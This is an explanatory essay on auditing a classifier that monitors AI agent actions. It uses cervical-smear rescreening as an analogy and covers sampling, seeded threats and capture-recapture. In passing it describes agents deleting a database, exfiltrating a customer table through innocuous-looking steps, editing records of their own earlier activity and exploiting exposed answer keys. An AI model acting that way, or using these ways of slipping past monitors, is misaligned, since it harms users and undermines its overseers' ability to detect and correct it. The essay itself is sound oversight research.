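In *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, reviewers reclassified as abnormal 16 of 59 usable smears (27%) from women who later had cancer, and none of 122 from a comparison group of women without cervical disease. They were clearly not calling every smear abnormal. But if they knew which women had developed cancer, we can't tell how much of the difference came from that knowledge and how much from the disease. The Polish audit mixed 374 suspected misses with 866 other slides, which made it harder for its three pathologists to guess which slides were the suspected misses.

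Screening can miss a cancer even when the cytotechnologist reads the smear correctly, because the sample may contain no abnormal cells. Likewise, an agent's deletion of a database doesn't show that the earlier actions the classifier allowed looked dangerous with the information available then. An investigator who knows about the deletion can easily see warnings in those actions. To test whether they did look dangerous at the time, the team could mix them with similar actions from sessions that ended harmlessly and give them all to a reviewer who doesn't know the outcomes.

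Look-back reviews also can't measure the pool miss rate, which is the share of smears read as negative that were actually abnormal, because they include only patients whose disease somebody eventually found. CDC warns that published "false-negative rates" range from under 1% to 93%, partly because some studies chose high-risk patients and others reported the pool miss rate instead.

### HPV tests and computer-assisted reading

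Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes almost all cervical cancer, and some patients are now tested for the virus first and have a smear read only if that test is positive. In a survey described by Michael Henry, only two laboratories got more than a quarter of their slides from patients screened this way. He warns that these slides contain more lesions than those from a general population, so including them changes a laboratory's overall statistics. A reader's results could therefore change without any change in skill.

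The HPV result also gives laboratories a better way to choose slides for rereading. A negative smear from a woman with a positive HPV test is an obvious candidate, because that test doesn't depend on what the cytotechnologist saw. CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, reports that the College's inspection checklist now calls for the 10% review to include such cases. Some laboratories reread all of them.

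The 10% rule covers only smears that a cytotechnologist has read. If a woman's HPV test is negative and nobody examines her cells, rereading smears won't reveal an error in the HPV test. Her case is like traffic that the classifier never scored.

Computers now also help with the first reading by selecting the parts of a slide a person should look at. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* describes such devices, and says that the whole slide is reviewed manually if anything in those parts looks suspicious. In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening*, a researcher using such a device viewed 22 fields per slide and screened about 130 slides a day, compared with 100 by hand. When those fields look normal, the rest of the slide can go unread, so a second reader who views only the same 22 fields cannot find abnormal cells outside them.

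## How to design a spot check of low-scoring agent actions

A team planning a spot check has to make most of its decisions before anyone reads an action. If it leaves a choice until afterwards, it may pick the option that makes the classifier look better, often without meaning to. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves guarantees for audits of this kind, all of which require the team to fix both the classifier and the audit rule before it sees any labels.

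### Fix the claim

A claim about how many threats the classifier misses can be tested only if it names the period, the agents, the kinds of harm, the highest acceptable rate and the confidence level. For example, a team might claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of September's low-scoring actions were threats. The claim determines how many actions the team needs to review. To support this one, it would need to review about 1,000 and find no threats. If a team instead reviews as many actions as it has time for and then decides what to claim, it may well choose a claim about recall that its sample can't support.

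Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a limit on how much a smarter sampling method can reduce the number of actions a team must read. Suppose the team wants to show that a pool of 990,000 actions contains at most 11 misses, which means a recall of 90% in the running example. It accepts a 5% chance of certifying a pool with more than 11 misses and wants at least a 90% chance of certifying a pool with none. The team must then read about 70,000 low-scoring actions on average, even if it also reads every flagged action and uses what it has found to choose each new one. A simple random sample requires reading 219,000, so a smarter method could cut the reading by at most about two thirds.

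This limit applies to methods that work regardless of where the misses are. A team that does fewer reviews because it trusts the classifier's scores is assuming that the scores indicate where the misses are.

### Choose what counts as one item

An agent can cause harm through several actions that each look harmless. For example, it might read a customer table, save it to a temporary file, compress the file, rename it as a log and copy it to a folder that an outside company can open. A reviewer who saw only one of these actions would probably judge it safe.

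Suppose the 990,000 actions come from 19,800 sessions of 50 actions each, and 100 of those sessions contain a leak like this. The pool then holds 500 actions that are part of a leak, and a sample of 2,000 will include about one of them. If reviewers see only the action itself, they will mark it safe, and a larger sample will not help.

Reading whole sessions would reveal the leak, but 2,000 actions cover only 40 sessions. A sample that size has an 18% chance of including at least one of the 100. The bound on ordinary single-action threats also gets much weaker, because actions within a session resemble one another.

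A better compromise is to draw single actions but show the reviewer the user's request and the earlier steps. The reviewer counts an action as a miss if it completes a harm, given the earlier steps. Each leak then counts once, at its fifth step. The chance of catching at least one leak is still 18%, but the bound on single-action threats stays at 0.15%. If an agent keeps a memory file between sessions, the reviewer may need to see the earlier sessions too.

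The team could count any step of a leak instead of only the last. The team would then be about five times as likely to sample a given leak, but would have to divide its count by five to estimate the number of leaks.

### List the traffic and draw at random

The list of actions should come from a source other than the classifier's log, such as the records of the tools the agents called. The classifier's log omits actions that never reached the classifier, which is why Anthropic's contractor traffic went unnoticed for eleven months. The team then sorts the actions into flagged, low-scoring and unscored, and notes why each group of unscored actions wasn't scored, because an exemption for file edits needs a different fix from a switched-off classifier.

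A computer should draw the sample at random, and the team should save the settings so that someone else can repeat the draw. Taking every 500th action is riskier, because scheduled agents repeat the same steps and the sample may keep including the same one.

If the record of a sampled action is missing, the team shouldn't substitute another action, because the record may be missing for a reason connected with the harm, as in the AISI case where an agent edited its earlier activity. Missing records can also matter more than sampling error. If 12 of 1,200 records are missing and the other 1,188 are clean, the upper bound on the threat rate is about 0.25% if the missing records are like the rest, but about 1.6% if all 12 were threats.

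### Write the label rules and decide what a find triggers

Where reviewers draw the line between a threat and a doubtful case can change the result more than chance does. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), people graded agent transcripts for flaws in the tests the agents were taking, such as a visible answer key. The grades were 0 (no evidence), 1 (potential), 2 (clear) and 3 (clear, and affecting the result). One set of 298 transcripts had 32 cases of exposed answers graded 2 or higher, or 63 if potential cases were included.

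A spot check needs written rules, with examples, for what counts as a threat and who decides doubtful cases. Otherwise, a team that finds one borderline action among 2,000 can decide afterwards that it doesn't count, which lowers the upper bound from 0.24% to 0.15%. The team should also report doubtful cases separately.

The plan should specify what happens after a single confirmed threat. At a minimum, the company contains any damage and the team publishes the higher bound. Reviewers should also search the rest of the pool for similar actions, but they must not include those actions in the estimate, because they were not drawn at random.

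Developers will then want to fix the classifier, and they will need a fresh sample to check the changed version. If they add a rule that catches the missed threat and rescore the same 2,000 actions, they will find no misses, but only because they had already seen the one in that sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even learning just whether a classifier passed or failed gives some information about where it misses things.

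### Measure reviewer sensitivity with seeded positives

Finding no threats means little if the reviewers wouldn't recognise one. To measure the reviewers' sensitivity, the team mixes known threats (seeds) into the review, in the same format as the real actions, and counts how many they catch. If a second person confirms each threat the reviewers flag, the seeds should go through that step too, because the second person may dismiss a real threat.

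If reviewers catch 54 of 60 seeds, their observed sensitivity is 90%. Dividing the bound from 2,000 clean reviews by 0.9 raises it from about 0.15% to about 0.17%. But 90% is only an estimate, and the correction that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive requires a known minimum sensitivity. Catching 54 of 60 shows, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is at least about 81%. Using 81% gives a bound of 0.18%, but the sensitivity bound and the bound from the clean reviews each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team can allow 2.5% for each, which gives a bound of 0.23%, or about 2,300 misses.

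A test with too few seeds can fail a good reviewer. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* gives the number of known relevant documents a search must find to show 80% recall at 95% confidence, and the same figures apply to a reviewer looking for seeds. The last column is the chance that a reviewer with a true sensitivity of 90% passes.

| Seeds | Catches needed to show 80% sensitivity | Chance that a 90% reviewer passes |
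|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 30 | 28 | 41% |
| 50 | 45 | 62% |
| 106 | 92 | 89% |

Mohl and colleagues also settled on a target of about 100 confirmed positives, which is enough to show that a scanner with 85% sensitivity catches at least about 78% of positives. Collecting that many was difficult because, at a prevalence of 10%, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts. Even after oversampling transcripts that their scanners had flagged, they had only 62 positives for one kind of flaw and between 10 and 20 for each of the others. With ten positives, the 95% interval for one scanner's sensitivity ran from 42% to 100%.

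Threats are so rare in agent traffic that a team will usually have to make most of its seeds. It should run each seed through the classifier and keep only those that score below the threshold, because the reviewers' task is to recognise threats the classifier misses.

Seeds must also be as hard to recognise as real misses. Mohl and colleagues made artificial cases by giving agents the answers to their tasks. Many agents ignored the answers and did the work anyway, which left little trace in the transcript. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answers, the scanners flagged nearly every case, but those transcripts were much less realistic. Sensitivity measured only on such cases would be far too high.

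Suppose 40 of the 60 seeds are obvious and 20 are subtle, and reviewers catch all 40 obvious ones and 14 of the subtle ones. Their overall sensitivity is 90%, but if the real misses are all subtle, the relevant sensitivity is 70% and the bound is 0.21%. With only 20 subtle seeds, the true sensitivity to subtle misses could be as low as 49%, which would raise the bound to about 0.30%. The team should therefore report the result for each kind of seed separately.

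Reviewers may also learn to spot the seeds by signs of editing, such as placeholder names or odd timestamps. Adding harmless decoys made the same way can reveal this, because reviewers who flag many decoys are probably reacting to the editing. Ten rewrites of one attack are not ten independent seeds, since a reviewer who recognises one version will probably recognise the others.

Even good seeds can only represent threats that somebody has thought of. Seeds also change the review, because a reviewer who sees a threat every 20 actions will probably stay more alert than one who never sees any. The measured sensitivity therefore applies to reviews that contain seeds and may not hold for reviews without them.

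### Estimate what two detectors both missed

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undetected threats from the overlap between two detectors. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one detector finds 40 confirmed threats, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Together they have found 46. The second detector caught 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all threats, its 30 finds imply a total of 50. Chapman's formula, a version that is more reliable for small counts, gives almost the same answer:

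total = (40 + 1) × (30 + 1) ÷ (24 + 1) − 1 ≈ 50

So about four threats escaped both detectors. People must confirm the flags before making this estimate, because a false alarm on only one list would inflate it.

The weak point is the 60%. It is the second detector's catch rate on threats that the first one caught, but the calculation needs its catch rate on threats that the first one missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that this second rate determines exactly how much another detector adds. If both detectors have trouble with the same threats, it will be lower than 60%, and the six threats that only the second detector found will represent a larger hidden group:

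| Second detector's catch rate on threats the first missed | Total threats | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 4 |
| 20% | 70 | 24 |
| 10% | 100 | 54 |

The transcripts with exposed answers allow a test on real data, because Mohl and colleagues had people grade them without help from the scanners. A scanner using GPT-5.4 found 17 of the 32 cases, and one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 15. Twelve cases were on both lists, so the scanners found 20 between them. Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 21 from these counts, but people had found 12 cases that both scanners missed. Sonnet caught 71% of the cases that GPT-5.4 caught (12 of 17), but only 20% of the cases that GPT-5.4 missed (3 of 15).

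A team should usually treat a capture-recapture estimate as a minimum. The estimate can be too high if each detector tends to catch the threats the other misses, but detectors that read the same transcript are more likely to miss the same threats, which makes the estimate too low. Pairing a transcript monitor with one that reads network traffic should reduce this overlap. Running the same model twice is a poor choice, because Mohl and colleagues found that two runs of one scanner agreed much more closely than scanners built on different models.

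### Repeat the check without biasing it

Most teams will want to repeat the check as traffic changes. If a team reads 200 random actions a week and finds no threats, the upper bound on each week's threat rate is 1.5%. After ten weeks with equal traffic, it can pool the 2,000 reviews to get a bound of 0.15% on the average rate over the whole period. If the developers changed the classifier after week five, only the last 1,000 reviews apply to the current version, so its bound is 0.30%.

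Pooling is valid if the team fixed the ten weeks in advance, but not if it stops as soon as the result looks good. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* gives an example of the bias that this kind of stopping causes. Every document in a large collection is relevant, and the lawyers want to stop when they have found half. They mark ten documents at random beforehand and stop when they reach the fifth. On average, the fifth of ten random documents comes 5/11 of the way through the collection, so they stop at a recall of about 45%, although their sample shows 50%.

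To show a threat rate below 0.3%, a team needs about 1,000 reviews with no threats, 1,581 with one, 2,099 with two, or 2,585 with three. Any of these tests is valid if the team chooses it in advance. If the team instead starts with 1,000 reviews and extends the sample to the next size each time it fails a test, it has an 11% chance of passing one of the four when the true rate is exactly 0.3%, compared with 5% for a single test.

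One solution is to split the 5% among the planned tests. If each of the four tests gets 1.25%, the first requires about 1,460 clean reviews instead of 1,000.

Another solution lets the team check its results after every review. The team starts a tally at 1, multiplies it by 1.002 after each harmless action, and divides it by 3 after each threat. It accepts the claim that the threat rate is below 0.3% when the tally reaches 20. If the true rate is 0.3% or more, the tally does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can stop at any time, but to accept the claim it must review about 1,500 harmless actions, plus about 550 more for each threat it finds.

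### Choose the reviewers and limit what they read

At two minutes per action, 2,000 reviews take 67 hours. If reading the earlier steps raises the time to six minutes per action, the reviews take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. A language model can review far more actions than a person, and that can outweigh lower sensitivity, as it did when laboratories looked briefly at every smear.

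Suppose a model reads 20,000 random actions and people check everything it flags. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested give a rough idea of how well the model might do, although they looked for flaws in tests, not for threats. The GPT-5.4 scanner caught 25% of one kind of flaw with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and 74% of another kind with a false-alarm rate of 11%.

| Reviewer | Actions read | Sensitivity | Upper bound if no threats found | False alarms for people to check |
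|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 90% | 0.17% | few |
| Model, weaker case | 20,000 | 25% | 0.06% | about 600 |
| Model, stronger case | 20,000 | 74% | 0.02% | about 2,200 |

Even the weaker model gives a better bound than the people do. But the second model produces 2,200 false alarms, more than the number of actions in the people's sample. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity is known and that the model shares no blind spot with the classifier, so people should also read a random sample that doesn't depend on the model's flags.

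People are an imperfect standard too. Mohl and colleagues report that their graders often had reasonable disagreements, and that the scanners found some flaws that people would have struggled to find unaided. It is sensible to have people and a model read the same random sample separately, then have a different person judge everything that either of them flagged.

Privacy may limit which sessions reviewers can read. Anthropic's study of harm in flagged sessions used only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. If accounts that allow review produce 60% of the pool, a random sample from them can bound the number of misses only among those 594,000 actions. The bound doesn't extend to the other 396,000, because their users may do different work. The company could ask those customers to run the check themselves and share only the counts.

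Removing names and secrets before review protects users, but it can remove the evidence. A reviewer who can't see the address in an upload command may not be able to tell a backup from a leak. The seeds should go through the same redaction, so the measured sensitivity includes this loss. The company should also limit who can open the sessions and set a date for deleting the copies.

### A plan for 2,000 reviews

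Suppose the team has 2,000 reviews for September's traffic. Of the 990,000 low-scoring actions, 20,000 are high-privilege, meaning that they can delete data, send it outside the company or change permissions. Another 500,000 actions never reached the classifier. The team divides its reviews as follows:

| Part | Reviews | Drawn from | Upper bound if no threats found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,200 | All 990,000 low-scoring actions | 0.25%, about 2,470 misses |
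| High-privilege | 500 | The 20,000 high-privilege actions | 0.6%, about 120 misses |
| Unscored | 200 | The 500,000 unscored actions | 1.5%, about 7,400 threats |
| Seeded | 100 | Known threats that score below the threshold | None; measures reviewer sensitivity |

Each bound separately holds at 95% confidence, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. The reviewers see all 2,000 actions in mixed order, without knowing which part an action belongs to.

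Using all 2,000 reviews on random actions would have lowered the first bound from 2,470 misses to 1,480. With 100 threats caught, that would only raise the lowest possible recall from 4% to 6%, and neither figure is good evidence that the classifier works well. The other 800 reviews are a better use of the team's time. The 500 weighted toward high-privilege actions barely change the bound for the whole pool, since the misses could all be elsewhere, but they put a much tighter limit on misses among the actions that can do the most damage. The 200 reviews of unscored actions give a weak bound and are mainly useful for showing what kinds of action bypass the classifier.

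Suppose the reviewers find no threats in the first three parts and catch 90 of the 100 seeds. Splitting the 5% risk equally between the random sample and the seeds raises the first bound from 2,470 to about 3,700 misses. The team could then report:

In September 2026 our classifier scored 1,000,000 agent actions and let 990,000 through. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,200 of these and found no threats. They also caught 90 of 100 known threats mixed into their work, so if the known threats resemble those our classifier misses, we can say with 95% confidence that it let through no more than about 3,700 threats. It caught only 100 that month, so it may still have missed most threats. We also found no threats in 500 high-privilege actions or in 200 actions that the classifier never scored. None of these results applies to later traffic.
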